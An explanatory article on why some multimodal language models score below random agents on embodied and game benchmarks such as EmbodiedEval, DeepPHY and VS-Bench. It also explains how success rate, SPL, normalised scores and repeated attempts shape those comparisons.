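# Multimodal language models that score below a random policy on embodied tasks, and what this says about their reliability

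## What is an embodied task, and why compare a model with random and human agents?

An embodied task is one that an agent completes by acting inside an environment, where each action changes what the agent observes next. Examples include finding a mug in an unfamiliar flat, driving to an address, and handing a person the object they pointed at. The environment can be a real room with a robot in it, but tests more often use a simulated room because a simulator can repeat the same setup many times.

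Multimodal language models take images or video as well as text. They learn mostly from material on the internet and describe pictures well. Researchers have also begun to let them choose the actions of an embodied agent. To find out how good those choices are, several groups have tested models in simulated homes, shops and streets and compared their scores with those of people and of an agent that picks its actions at random. Some models scored below the random agent on some of these tests. How much that matters depends on what the test requires and how it measures success.

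### The action loop

*SpatialWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that combines eight simulated environments, describes the loop in a standard form. The agent has a goal *g* in ordinary language. At step *t* it receives an image *o*ₜ from its own point of view. The history *H*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ) contains this image and all earlier images and actions. The agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses its next action, takes *g* and *H*ₜ and returns an action *a*ₜ. The simulator carries out the action, updates its world and renders the next image. The loop runs until the agent declares the task finished or exhausts its step budget, the maximum number of actions it may take before the attempt counts as failed.

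The agent never sees the full state of the world. A camera in the hallway does not show the kitchen counter, for example, so the agent must choose some actions purely for what they will reveal. Gao and colleagues also withhold depth readings and maps, so images are the agent's only evidence about its surroundings.

Step budgets vary widely, and comparing them requires knowing how much the agent can do in one step. *ALFRED* (Shridhar, Thomason and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of household chores, allows 1,000 fine-grained actions but stops an attempt after more than ten failed ones, such as bumping into a wall. Other benchmarks allow a few dozen actions, but each may move the agent across half a room.

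A language model produces text, so it needs software, called a harness, to connect it to the simulator. The harness supplies the images, keeps the history and turns the model's words into an action. *Agentick* (Berseth, 2026), a benchmark of 37 grid-based tasks, also counts the system prompt and the method of eliciting reasoning as parts of the harness. Both of Agentick's built-in harnesses give the model only the current observation, with no memory of earlier steps, and one also prompts it to reason briefly before it acts. A model that walks in circles under either harness may be doing so because it has no record of where it has been. *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (Anthropic) treats a test of an agent as a test of the harness and model together.

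### One episode in EmbodiedEval

*EMBODIEDEVAL* (Cheng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) contains 328 tasks in 125 simulated scenes. The tasks cover navigation, handling objects, dealing with people, and answering questions about a place's contents and layout. In one, a person asks the agent to go to the kitchen, come back, and report whether there are any extra cups.

The simulator places the agent at its starting point, in front of the person, and returns a first-person image, 448 pixels square with a 90-degree field of view. The model also gets a numbered list of options. Some options move the agent forward to the next waypoint, turn it left or right to face another, or tilt its view up or down. The waypoints form a fixed network across the scene, so the model does not have to name coordinates. Tasks with objects or people add interactions such as "pick up", "wash" or "hand over", including a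 few distractors that the task does not require. When the task ends in a report, as this one does, the list also includes eight written answers, and the annotators wrote the wrong ones to be tempting.

The model writes out its reasoning and the number of the action it chooses. The simulator executes it and returns a new image with a note of whether the action worked. "Pick up" works only if the object is in view and very close, and trying too early wastes a step. The next prompt includes the earlier images, actions and notes, along with the step budget and a warning against moving in circles. Cheng and colleagues set the budget at 24 steps, and their expert demonstrations took 10.72 on average, so a typical task leaves room for a fair number of mistakes.

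A program decides whether the attempt succeeded. For the cups task, it checks that the agent passed through the kitchen doorway, returned to its starting place, and chose the right answer. The program ignores anything the model writes about its own progress. Anthropic makes the same distinction for software agents. An agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

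Choosing an answer is final. A wrong answer ends the episode even if steps remain, and a right one given from the kitchen would leave the condition about returning unmet. In tasks without an answer, the program checks the conditions after every step and ends the episode once they all hold, so the agent never has to declare that it is done. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018) had recommended against this kind of rule in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, because an agent can stumble on a goal without understanding that it has arrived. In their protocol, a navigation attempt succeeds only if the agent issues a "DONE" action close enough to the goal. The choice of rule directly affects the random agent, which can reach a goal by chance but cannot recognise that it has done so.

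### Success rate, partial credit and path length

The simplest measure is the success rate, the share of tasks that an agent fully completes. An attempt that fails at the last step gets no credit.

Goal-condition success gives partial credit by measuring the share of a task's conditions that the agent met, averaged over episodes. Shridhar and colleagues use the example of putting a hot slice of potato on the counter, which they break into four conditions: a potato is sliced, a slice is hot, a slice is on the counter, and the hot slice is the one on the counter. An agent that slices the potato and puts a cold slice on the counter scores 2/4, or 50%.

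SPL, success weighted by path length, takes the route into account. Anderson and colleagues define it over *N* episodes as

SPL = (1/*N*) × Σ *S*ᵢ × ℓᵢ / max(*p*ᵢ, ℓᵢ)

where *S*ᵢ is 1 if episode *i* succeeded and 0 otherwise, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest route to the goal, and *p*ᵢ is the length of the route the agent took. An agent that always succeeds but walks twice as far as necessary gets 0.5. So does one that succeeds half the time by the best route.

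In an invented episode, an agent has to fetch a mug from the kitchen and put it on the desk. The program checks three conditions: the agent has passed the kitchen doorway, it has picked up the mug, and the mug is on the desk. The shortest route is 10 metres, but the agent tries the bathroom first, walks 16 metres in all and puts the mug down on step 20. Success is 1, goal-condition success is 3/3, or 100%, and SPL is 1 × 10/16 = 0.625. If the agent instead reaches the desk and turns on the spot, still holding the mug, until the budget runs out, success and SPL both fall to 0, while goal-condition success is still 2/3, or 67%.

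SPL does not penalise turning in place, which adds no distance, as Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues (2020) point out in *ObjectNav Revisited*. They also warn against comparing SPL across datasets whose best routes differ much in length, since the same detour lowers the score more on a short route. The path-weighted scores in ALFRED avoid the problem with turning by counting actions instead of metres. If an expert needed 10 actions for the mug and the agent used 20, a successful attempt would score 0.5. EmbodiedEval also measures efficiency against an expert demonstration, and reports SPL for its navigation and interaction tasks but not for its questions.

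The measures reward different things, so the ranking of two agents can change with the measure used. For example, an agent that wanders through many doorways but completes no task will have some goal-condition success and an SPL of zero. A report that a model scored "below random" therefore needs to name the measure.

### What the random and human scores are for

A success rate of 8% is hard to interpret by itself, because it could reflect real skill at a hard task or be no better than choosing actions at random.

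Testers settle that with a random policy, which in EmbodiedEval draws uniformly from the list of options at every step. In the notation above, it ignores both *g* and *H*ₜ and gives each of *n* options the probability 1/*n*. Its score is what an agent scores without looking. Testers usually have to run the random agent to find this score, and run it again whenever they change the task. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, measuring random play on both the original and modified versions of a set of Atari games.

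An agent can score lower than a random policy. For example, an agent that only turns left will never reach the kitchen, which a random agent sometimes reaches. A model that knew nothing about the task and chose evenly among the options would match the random policy on average, so a model that stays below it over many episodes must be favouring some choices in a way that hurts its performance.

Comparing a model with people helps avoid a different mistake, blaming the model for a test that nobody could pass. Anthropic advises that when a strong model fails a task in every one of many trials, the cause is more often a broken task than an incapable model. An expert's demonstration proves that a solution exists, but not that a newcomer could find it from the images and controls available. Cheng and colleagues therefore also recruited people unfamiliar with the tasks, who played through the simulator's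 interface with the same observations and actions as the models. If those people succeed, the images are clear enough and the budget is long enough, at least for someone with a lifetime's practice at walking around buildings. Because people have that practice and a model may not, a gap between their scores shows that the model lacks something but doesn't identify what it lacks.

Some benchmarks use a program instead of a human as the upper reference. The programs in Agentick, which Berseth calls oracles, can use the simulator's data to locate things and compute paths. Their success shows that a task can be solved, but not that the images contain enough information to solve it.

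With both references in hand, testers can put a model on a common scale:

normalised score = 100 × (model − random) / (reference − random)

The random policy gets 0 on this scale and the reference agent gets 100. Suppose the random policy completes 10% of the tasks and the human reference agent completes 90%. A model that completes 34% has a normalised score of 100 × (34 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 30, and one that completes 6% has a score of 100 × (6 − 10) / (90 − 10) = −5.

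The scale is lopsided when the underlying measure is a success rate. No agent can complete fewer than 0% of the tasks, so the worst normalised score in this example is −12.5, and a small negative score can mean that an agent completed far fewer tasks than the random policy. If the random policy completes no tasks, no agent can score below it. In games that deduct points, scores may fall much further below random.

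The meaning of 100 also varies. *D4RL* (2020), a collection of datasets for training control policies, uses this formula, but its expert score comes from a hand-written controller in one domain, a trained policy in another, and an estimate of the highest possible score in a third. *VS-Bench* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a set of ten multi-player games for multimodal models, puts random agents at 0 and oracle agents at 100. A score of 40 may therefore mean very different things on different benchmarks, but a negative score on any of them means that the agent did worse than random.

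### Why questions about still images test something else

Many tests of multimodal models consist of an image or a recorded video, a question and sometimes a list of answers. Gao and colleagues call this passive evaluation. Somebody else has pointed the camera and normally made sure that the answer is in the picture. The cups task also includes a multiple-choice question, but to answer it without guessing, the model must first find the kitchen, decide when it has looked in enough places, and keep a count in its history while it walks back. A model that can identify every cup in a photograph could still fail this task because it never turned towards the right door.

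In an episode, a wrong turn also changes every image after it, whereas a wrong answer in a set of separate questions loses one point and doesn't affect the next question. If a task took 11 steps and every step had to be right, a model that got each step right 95% of the time would finish only about 57% of its attempts (0.95¹¹ ≈ 0.57). Real episodes allow more error than that, since an agent can often turn back, but it will do so on purpose only if it notices the mistake.

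Random guessing on a single question with eight answers is correct 12.5% of the time. But an embodied episode can last up to 24 actions, some of which end it early, so the practical way to find the chance level is to run the random policy and measure its score.

Questions about images still help separate errors of perception from errors of action, if the images come from the same environment as the task. Xu and colleagues collected 400 labelled samples from actual play in each of their ten games and tested whether models could recognise the positions, orientations and game status in them. They then scored the same models on playing the games, so a model's poor result in a game can be compared with how well it reads the screen.

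## Which models have scored below random, and by how much?

Three benchmarks published since January 2025, EmbodiedEval, DeepPHY and VS-Bench, ran multimodal models and a random agent on the same tasks. In all three, some models scored below the random agent on part of the benchmark, by widely varying amounts. In EmbodiedEval, the difference was one or two tasks in a category. In DeepPHY's pool game, a leading model from spring 2025 succeeded about half as often as the random agent.

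Nearly all the models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them. The scores apply only to the models tested, and a later model could do much better or fail in some other way. Some of the models are open, so anyone can download their trained weights, while outsiders can use the proprietary ones only through the developer's service. It also matters whether a model is a reasoning model, which works through many intermediate steps before it answers, or a chat model, which answers more directly.

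### Household tasks: no model below random overall

EmbodiedEval's 328 tasks fall into five categories: navigation, object interaction, social interaction, attribute questions and spatial questions. Attribute questions are about what is in a place and what it is like, and spatial questions are about sizes, distances and layout.

Cheng and colleagues tested 19 models. Five were proprietary: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash, and Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Max. The other 14 were open models with 7 billion to 76 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns during training. Six of the open models received a video of the episode so far, and the rest received separate images.

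No model scored below the random agent overall. The random agent completed 5.49% of the tasks, and the lowest-scoring model, the open model VILA-40B, completed 6.40%. GPT-4o did best among the models with 25.00%, while non-expert humans completed 97.26%. On a scale where the random agent scores 0 and the humans score 100, GPT-4o scored about 21.

The shortfalls appear when the results are split by category. The table gives success rates in percent, and the task counts were calculated from the published percentages.

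| Category | Tasks | Random | Humans | GPT-4o | Lowest model score | Models below random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute questions | 95 | 11.58 | 98.95 | 35.79 | 13.68 | 0 of 19 |
| Spatial questions | 52 | 7.69 | 92.31 | 32.69 | 3.85 | 3 of 19 |
| Navigation | 58 | 3.45 | 96.55 | 31.03 | 0 | 2 of 19 |
| Object interaction | 89 | 0 | 97.75 | 10.11 | 0 | none possible |
| Social interaction | 34 | 2.94 | 100 | 11.76 | 0 | 6 of 19 |

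In navigation, the random agent completed two of the 58 tasks, while VILA-8B completed one and VILA-40B completed none. On the 52 spatial questions, the random agent answered four correctly, InternVL2-40B and LLaVA-NEXT-72B answered three each, and Oryx-34B answered two. In social tasks, the random agent completed one of 34, and six models scored 0%. These models all scored below random, but differences of one or two tasks could easily be luck, so the scores are not yet evidence that any model's policy is worse than random.

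An overall average can hide a weakness. VILA-40B beat the random agent on EmbodiedEval only because of attribute questions, the part of the benchmark closest to ordinary image description. It got 17 of these right, and the random agent got 11. On the other 233 tasks, VILA-40B succeeded 4 times and the random agent 7 times. Oryx-34B succeeded 6 times on those 233 tasks, so it would also have scored below random if the benchmark had left out attribute questions.

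Counting partial credit adds a few more cases. In object interaction, the random agent completed no tasks but met 6.18% of the goal conditions. Three open models met fewer: VILA-40B with 3.93%, VILA-8B with 3.46% and VideoLLaMA2-7B with 1.63%. In navigation, the random agent met 8.76% of the conditions, against 5.75% for VILA-40B and 4.89% for LLaVA-Video-7B. LLaVA-Video-7B completed as many navigation tasks as the random agent, so its success rate there was not below random. In social tasks, LLaVA-Video-7B met 5.15% of the conditions, VILA-8B 6.37% and VideoLLaMA2-7B 7.35%, against 8.33% for the random agent. No model was below random overall on either goal conditions or success rate.

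The models look much worse on SPL, which discounts success by the length of the route. In social tasks, 15 of the 19 had an SPL below the random agent's 2.94, including Gemini 1.5 Flash and every open model. But the random agent's SPL equals its success rate there, which can happen only if its single success took a route no longer than the expert's. A model that also completed one task but took a detour scored lower. Because the comparison depends on one short episode, it does not support any conclusion about the 15 models.

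None of the five proprietary models had a success rate below random in any category, although Gemini 1.5 Flash matched the random agent in social tasks. Cheng and colleagues also tested the models' choice of actions more directly, by counting how often an attempted interaction, such as picking something up, happened under conditions that allowed it to work. The rate was 2.79% for the random agent, between 8.6% and 11.34% for the proprietary models, and 96.81% for humans. The models were therefore better than random at judging when they could act, but about nine in ten of their attempts were still made when the action could not work.

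### Physics puzzles: large shortfalls in some environments and none in others

*DeepPHY* (Xu, Bu and colleagues, August 2025) is a benchmark that combines six physics simulators and games. These environments are only loosely embodied, because the agent views the scene from the side or from above and has no body in it, but it can see and respond to the physical consequences of its actions.

In PHYRE, the model places one ball in a two-dimensional scene, choosing from 25 positions and five sizes, so that the resulting collisions make a green ball touch a target. In I-PHYRE, the model removes blocks at chosen moments so that red balls drop off the bottom of the scene. In Kinetix, the model controls small machines by switching up to four motors and two thrusters on and off, to make a green part touch a blue one without touching a red one. The other three are the pool simulator Pooltool and the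 commercial games Angry Birds and Cut the Rope.

The designers made the controls easier than in the original environments. They replaced most continuous settings with short lists of options, and in several environments they numbered the objects the model could use. In pool, the software aims the cue ball at the lowest-numbered ball on the table, and the model chooses only one of three speeds and one of nine points at which to strike.

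The results cover 16 models and a random agent called MOCK. (The paper's text gives 17 models, which matches the tables only if MOCK is counted.) Four are open models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL family, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The other twelve are proprietary models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with Claude 4, Gemini 2.5, o3 and o4-mini among the newest. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved within the permitted attempts or steps when models were prompted only for an action. The Kinetix row uses images without numbered parts.

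| Environment | Tasks | MOCK | Models below MOCK | Lowest model | Highest model | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYRE | 1,000 | 7.64 | 3 of 16 | Claude 4 Sonnet, 2.45 | o3, 23.06 | not reported |
| I-PHYRE | 40 | 62.50 | 11 of 16 | Qwen-32B, 17.50 | o3, 81.67 | not reported |
| Kinetix | 74 | 20.04 | 10 of 16 | Qwen-3B, 10.34 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 26.69 | not reported |
| Pooltool | 100 | 48.00 | 8 of 16 | Qwen-32B, 14.29 | GPT-4o-mini, 100 | 100 |
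| Angry Birds | 34 | 17.65 | 0 of 16 | Qwen-3B, 17.65 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 41.18 | 64.71 |
| Cut the Rope | 88 | 11.36 | 4 of 16 | Qwen-32B, 6.82 | Claude 4 Opus, 26.14 | 41.36 |

Xu, Bu and colleagues write that most models, especially open ones, could not beat MOCK. Most models did fail to beat it in I-PHYRE and Kinetix, but half failed in pool, a minority in PHYRE and Cut the Rope, and none in Angry Birds.

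Pool has some of the widest gaps. MOCK, the random baseline, potted the 9-ball within 15 shots in 48% of trials, compared with 18% for Qwen-72B, 25.67% for o3, 34.5% for GPT-4o and 44% for Claude 4 Sonnet. On a normalised scale where MOCK scores 0 and the human players score 100, o3 scores about −43 and Qwen-72B about −58. Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 75% of trials, and GPT-4o-mini succeeded in all of them by repeating one shot that happened to work. The human players also succeeded every time, but needed 12.34 of the 15 shots on average.

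In I-PHYRE, whether a model scores below random depends on how many attempts count. The random policy, MOCK, solved 20.5% of the puzzles at the first attempt, and 11 of the 16 models did better. After ten attempts MOCK had solved 62.5%, and 11 of the 16 models were below it. Qwen-3B is the most extreme case. It solved 35.83% at the first attempt, close to o3's 39.17%, but only 38.33% after ten. Judged on first attempts alone, it would have been one of the better models on the test. Only the ten-attempt score includes what a model does after it fails.

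The Kinetix average hides how much worse the models did against MOCK on hard levels than on easy ones. On the ten small levels, only Qwen-3B scored below MOCK's 30%, and several models exceeded 50%. On the 40 large levels, which require several motors and thrusters to work together, MOCK solved 10.83%, and every model except o4-mini (11.5%) solved less. Chance probably explains some of this gap, since MOCK solved only 6.67% of the large levels when the testers added labels to the images, which it does not use. With the labels, four of the 16 models beat that lower score and twelve scored below it.

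Of the three puzzle simulators, PHYRE has the fewest scores below random. Under the first version of the prompt, three models, none of them open, scored below MOCK's 7.64%: Claude 4 Sonnet with 2.45%, Claude 4 Opus with 7.16% and o4-mini with 7.52%. Opus and o4-mini were practically level with MOCK, while Sonnet was well below it. A second version of the prompt also asked the model to predict what its action would do. Under that version, Sonnet's score rose to 12.86%, but the three smaller Qwen models fell below MOCK.

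Of the two commercial games, Angry Birds and Cut the Rope, only Cut the Rope had models with success rates below random. In Angry Birds, Qwen-3B and MOCK each completed six levels and Qwen-7B completed seven, but both Qwen models earned 13 stars to MOCK's 14. Stars reward using fewer birds and causing more destruction. In Cut the Rope, the player cuts ropes and taps objects at the right moments to swing a sweet into a monster's mouth. GPT-4o-mini and three of the Qwen models completed between six and eight of the 88 levels, while MOCK completed ten.

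The human scores are only a rough guide to what people can do. The averages for pool and Angry Birds come from two of the paper's authors, neither an expert player, and the average for Cut the Rope comes from five crowd workers. Still, the scores show that the two commercial games are hard for people too. In Cut the Rope, the gap between Claude 4 Opus and the human average is about 15 percentage points, roughly the same as the gap between MOCK and Claude 4 Opus.

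### Games with other players: four models below random overall

VS-Bench, which Xu, Xu and colleagues presented at the CVPR computer vision conference in 2026, is the only one of the three benchmarks on which models scored below random overall. It is also the least like operating a household robot, because its ten games are only partly embodied. In some, the model moves a figure around a kitchen or a small grid but sees the scene from outside. Others are card and board games with no space to explore.

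Three of the games are cooperative. In the card game Hanabi, players see every hand but their own. In Overcooked, two chefs make soup together, and in Knights Archers Zombies, two fighters hold off approaching zombies. Four games are competitive: the board game Breakthrough, Kuhn poker (a very small version of poker), Atari Pong, and a game from the Multi-Agent Particle Environment (MPE) in which the model guards a target against a charging opponent. In the last three, Coin Dilemma, Monster Hunt and Battle of the Colors, players share a grid and can choose between individual and joint gain.

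The 15 models are six commercial reasoning models, six commercial chat models and three open models. The newest dated versions are from April 2025. All scores are normalised against oracles, which are trained agents or programs that play at or near the best known level.

OpenAI's o3 had the highest average of the models, 31.4, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 23.2. Four models, none using extended reasoning, had negative averages: Claude 3.7 Sonnet (−0.6), ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Vision Pro (−0.9), Meta's open model Llama 3.2 90B (−6.3) and xAI's Grok 2 Vision (−6.7). With its reasoning mode on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 18.1. The 26 college students who played with the same observations averaged 62.7.

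| Game | Models below random | Lowest model score | Highest model score | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanabi | 0 of 15 | 0 | 56.7 | 72.9 |
| Overcooked | 4 of 15 | −0.5 | 17.1 | 87.9 |
| Knights Archers Zombies | 7 of 15 | −5.3 | 29.5 | 84.2 |
| Breakthrough | 0 of 15 | 0 | 65.0 | 100 |
| Kuhn poker | 8 of 15 | −40.2 | 72.9 | 7.6 |
| Atari Pong | 9 of 15 | −0.9 | 8.6 | 66.5 |
| MPE | 2 of 15 | −58.2 | 39.4 | 22.4 |
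| Coin Dilemma | 5 of 15 | −9.6 | 33.1 | 38.1 |
| Monster Hunt | 2 of 15 | −0.4 | 24.9 | 66.0 |
| Battle of the Colors | 4 of 15 | −0.5 | 33.8 | 81.7 |

Kuhn poker and the MPE game account for most of the negative averages. Without Kuhn poker, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning off would average about 2, and Doubao 1.5 Vision Pro about 3.5. Grok 2 Vision's average of −6.7 comes mainly from its −58.2 in the MPE game, and would be about −1 without it. Llama 3.2 scored −39.4 and −29.6 in the two games.

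The poker scores need particular care because the whole scale from 0 to 100 covers only about a tenth of a chip per game. The opponent plays an equilibrium strategy, so even the oracle, which scores 100, only breaks even, while the random agent, which scores 0, lost about a tenth of a chip per game. A score of −40 means losing around 0.04 chips per game more than random play. The human players averaged only 7.6, and six of the models scored higher. Kuhn poker involves no movement or space, so a negative average that depends on it is very weak evidence about embodied tasks.

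The video games are more relevant here, but their normalised scales leave much less room below random than above it. In Knights Archers Zombies, the random agents killed one zombie per game on average and the oracle killed 20. A model that kills none gets 100 × (0 − 1) / (20 − 1), or −5.3, the lowest possible score. Four models have this score, including GPT-4.1, whose overall average is above random at 4.8. In Overcooked, four models have the lowest possible score of −0.5, which corresponds to a return of zero against a random average of 0.2. In Pong, nine models were below random by less than one point each, and the best model reached only 8.6, while the human players averaged 66.5. All 15 models scored close to zero in Pong, which matters more than whether a given model landed just above or just below it.

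### Where the shortfalls cluster

The largest gaps occur where the random agent does well. It solved 62.5% of the I-PHYRE puzzles and won 48% of the pool trials, so models could score far below it. In EmbodiedEval's object tasks, Hanabi and Breakthrough, the random agent got the minimum score, so no model could score below it, however poorly it performed. Seven open models completed none of EmbodiedEval's 89 object tasks, and nine of the 15 models in VS-Bench scored zero in Hanabi, the same as the random agents.

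On some tasks, models could have scored below random but none did. All 19 models beat the random score of 11.58% on EmbodiedEval's attribute questions, and no model completed fewer Angry Birds levels than MOCK. These tasks have no obvious common feature, since one requires recognising objects and the other requires aiming at a structure. Models scored below random more often on tasks that depend on navigation, coordinating several controls or acting at the right moment. Xu, Xu and colleagues likewise found that below-random scores were concentrated in the video games. Pool does not fit this pattern neatly, because the software does the aiming and the balls are at rest when the model chooses its shot.

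Open models scored below random more often than proprietary ones. In EmbodiedEval, eight of the 14 open models had a success rate below random in at least one category, and none of the five proprietary models did. Across DeepPHY's six environments, the four open models scored below MOCK in 14 of 24 model-environment pairings (58%), and the twelve proprietary models did so in 22 of 72 (31%). Openness itself may not be the reason, since many of the open models are small and DeepPHY's all come from one family. VS-Bench shows a clearer division between reasoning and chat models, with all six commercial reasoning models scoring above random overall.

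Strong models have scored below random too. GPT-4o was the best of the 19 models in EmbodiedEval, but in DeepPHY a version of it scored below MOCK in both I-PHYRE and pool. Gemini 2.5 Pro came second in VS-Bench but had the lowest score of any model in Coin Dilemma, −9.6. o3 led in PHYRE, I-PHYRE and VS-Bench as a whole, but it won barely a quarter of its pool trials, while random shots won almost half.

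## How can an agent that ignores what it sees score well?

The random agent that won almost half of DeepPHY's pool trials ignored the table, but it had 15 shots, and the software aimed each one at the right ball. On most tests, an agent that acts blindly will succeed some of the time. How often depends on the number of options at each step, the number of steps and attempts, and what ends an attempt. A random policy can therefore score 0% on one benchmark and above 60% on another.

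Many tests accept a range of action sequences and let the agent try again, which raises a random agent's score. If only one exact sequence worked, a random agent choosing among six options per step would find a three-action sequence once in 216 tries (6³) and a ten-action sequence once in about 60 million (6¹⁰).

### Repeated attempts

Suppose a random agent solves a puzzle in 5% of its attempts, and each attempt is independent. The chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so it has about a 40% chance of solving the puzzle at least once in ten attempts. For *k* attempts with a chance *p* of success on each, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

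A model might make the right choice on 15% of the puzzles but repeat the same choice after every failure. On the first attempt, its score is three times the random agent's. The random agent overtakes it on the fourth attempt and reaches 40% by the tenth, while the model stays at 15%. Whether this model scores above or below random therefore depends only on the number of attempts allowed.

Qwen-3B lost its early lead in much the same way in I-PHYRE, where every attempt restarts the same puzzle. The model solved no new puzzles after its second attempt, and the random agent passed it on the third (38.5% against 38.33%).

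The formula also assumes that every puzzle is equally easy to solve by chance. It predicts that the random agent's score in I-PHYRE should rise from 20.5% at the first attempt to 90% after ten. The score reached only 62.5%, presumably because some puzzles can be solved by almost any action and others by hardly any. Testers therefore have to run the random agent ten times to find the chance level for ten attempts.

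Extra attempts can still change the ranking a lot. In PHYRE, three of the 16 models scored below the random agent when each puzzle got one run of ten attempts. Xu and colleagues also report the share of puzzles that at least one of five runs solved. By that measure, the random agent rose from 7.8% to 22.7%, and 13 of the 16 models scored below it. Qwen-3B stayed at 8.2% however many runs it had. The models ran at a low temperature, which makes a model's output nearly the same each time, so a new run often added few new actions, while the random agent drew new ones every time.

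### A random walk down a corridor

Chance helps an agent in a different way when the task involves movement. Suppose a row of rooms runs along a corridor that is closed at one end, and the agent starts in the room at that end. At each move it goes forward or back with equal probability, except in the starting room, where it can only go forward.

Getting through the first door takes one move. At the second door, the agent goes through half the time. The other half it falls back, needs one move to return, and faces the same door again. If *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the average numbers of moves needed to get through the first and second doors, then

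*d*₂ = 1 + ½(*d*₁ + *d*₂), which gives *d*₂ = *d*₁ + 2 = 3.

The same reasoning applies at every later door, so each takes two more moves to get through than the one before: 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. The first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*², so the agent needs 16 moves on average to reach the room four doors away and 100 to reach the room ten doors away.

An agent that walked straight there would need four moves and ten. An agent that shuttles between the first two rooms never arrives.

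The random walker's score depends on the step budget. With 24 moves, it reaches the room four doors away in 82% of attempts but the room ten doors away in only 9%. With 200 moves, it reaches the room ten doors away in 89% of attempts. The shuttling agent scores 0% under either budget, so a larger budget would make it look much worse by comparison.

Real buildings are harder for a random walker, because rooms branch and the agent also spends actions on turning. EmbodiedEval's random agent completed just two navigation tasks, and its SPL there equalled its success rate of 3.45%, so neither success involved a detour. The goals were probably close, and a few lucky moves led straight to them. EmbodiedEval's human participants had a success rate of 96.55% and an SPL of 82.28%, so they took some detours, but they also completed the long tasks, where a detour is easy to make.

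### How one repeated shot won every pool game

In a puzzle that restarts after each failure, an agent that repeats a failed choice will fail again. In DeepPHY's pool game, the same choice of speed and spin produces a different shot each time, because the balls stay where the last shot left them and the software aims again.

GPT-4o-mini chose medium speed and top spin every time, and the simulator has no randomness, so its 100 trials were in effect one game played 100 times. The 9-ball dropped on the eighth shot in each. The resulting 100% score, which Xu and colleagues call misleading, is about as informative as a single win.

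The table shows the percentage of trials won by a given shot, first for the action-only prompt and then for the prompt for both an action and a prediction.

| Agent | Shot 1 | Shot 3 | Shot 6 | Shot 9 | Shot 12 | Shot 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.33 | 10 | 18.33 | 31.33 | 40 | 48 |
| GPT-4o-mini, first prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4o-mini, second prompt | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
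| Qwen-3B, first prompt | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Qwen-3B, second prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Qwen-7B, first prompt | 23.5 | 23.5 | 23.5 | 23.5 | 23.5 | 26.5 |

Xu and colleagues mark GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-3B as having fixed outputs under both prompts. As the shot limit rises, these models' scores jump between 0%, 50% and 100%, while the random agent's score climbs steadily. With a limit of six shots, GPT-4o-mini would have scored 0% under the first prompt and the random agent 18.33%. Under the second prompt, Qwen-3B scored 100% with 15 shots but would have scored 0% with 12. A model with fixed outputs can score far above or far below chance, depending here on the layout of the balls and the length of the game.

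Qwen-7B is a real example of the 15% model described earlier. It won 23.5% of its trials with the first shot, ten times the random agent's rate. Its next 14 shots added only three percentage points, and it finished with little more than half the random agent's score.

### What ends an attempt

A random agent can also end an attempt by accident. In EmbodiedEval's question tasks, any answer it draws is final. With eight answers and, say, five movements on the list, it picks an answer after 1.6 steps on average. It has seen almost nothing by then, but exploring the building first would not help, because it ignores what it sees. It is still right about one time in eight. EmbodiedEval's random agent answered 15 of the 147 questions correctly, or 10.2%.

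In the object tasks, a random agent can't score by guessing from a short list of answers. About 41% of its actions there were interactions such as "pick up", and only 2.79% of those could work. If each attempt at a task runs the full 24 steps, the agent makes roughly one valid interaction every four attempts. A task that requires picking something up and then putting it somewhere needs at least two valid interactions in the right order, so a score of 0% is unsurprising.

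Early stopping matters even more in *DivScene* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2024), which tested whether models could find named objects in 108 simulated houses. An agent can move forward 25 centimetres, turn left, turn right or declare itself done, and it succeeds if it ends less than 1.5 metres from the object with the object in view. Attempts can last 200 steps, but if a random agent chooses each action with equal probability, it declares itself done on its fourth action on average, after moving forward once. The random agent's 8.03% success rate must therefore come largely from attempts that began beside the object.

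Those quick endings are very efficient. Wang and colleagues also report success weighted by episode length, which resembles SPL but counts actions instead of distance. The random agent's success rate and weighted score were both 8.03%, so it lost nothing for wasted actions. Gemma 3, an open multimodal model, found the object in 18.98% of attempts, more than twice as often as the random agent, but took so many actions that its weighted score was only 5.55%.

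Of the 17 models that Wang and colleagues tested without further training, ten had a lower weighted score than the random baseline, but all 17 had a higher success rate. The paper's statement that most models failed to outperform the random baseline is therefore true of the weighted score but not of the success rate.

### What testers build into a baseline

Testers also decide which actions a random agent can pick from. In EmbodiedEval, it picks from a prepared list that leaves out most useless actions. The models get the same list, but unlike the random agent, they can write a reply that the software cannot read.

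*ALFRED* gives its random agent no such help. At each step the agent picks one of 13 actions at random. For the seven actions that handle objects, it must also mark the object's pixels, which it does at random, so it will seldom select anything useful. Because one of the actions is "stop", the agent has less than a 2% chance of lasting 50 steps, the average length of an expert demonstration. The agent scored 0% on every part of the benchmark, even after the testers removed the limit on failed actions. People scored 91% on a sample of the tasks.

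The random agent in *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Anderson, Wu and colleagues, 2017) is much less random. In the paper's Room-to-Room dataset, an agent must follow written directions through photographs of real buildings and stop within three metres of the goal. The random agent turns to a random heading, makes five successful forward moves and stops. Whenever it can't move forward, it turns right.

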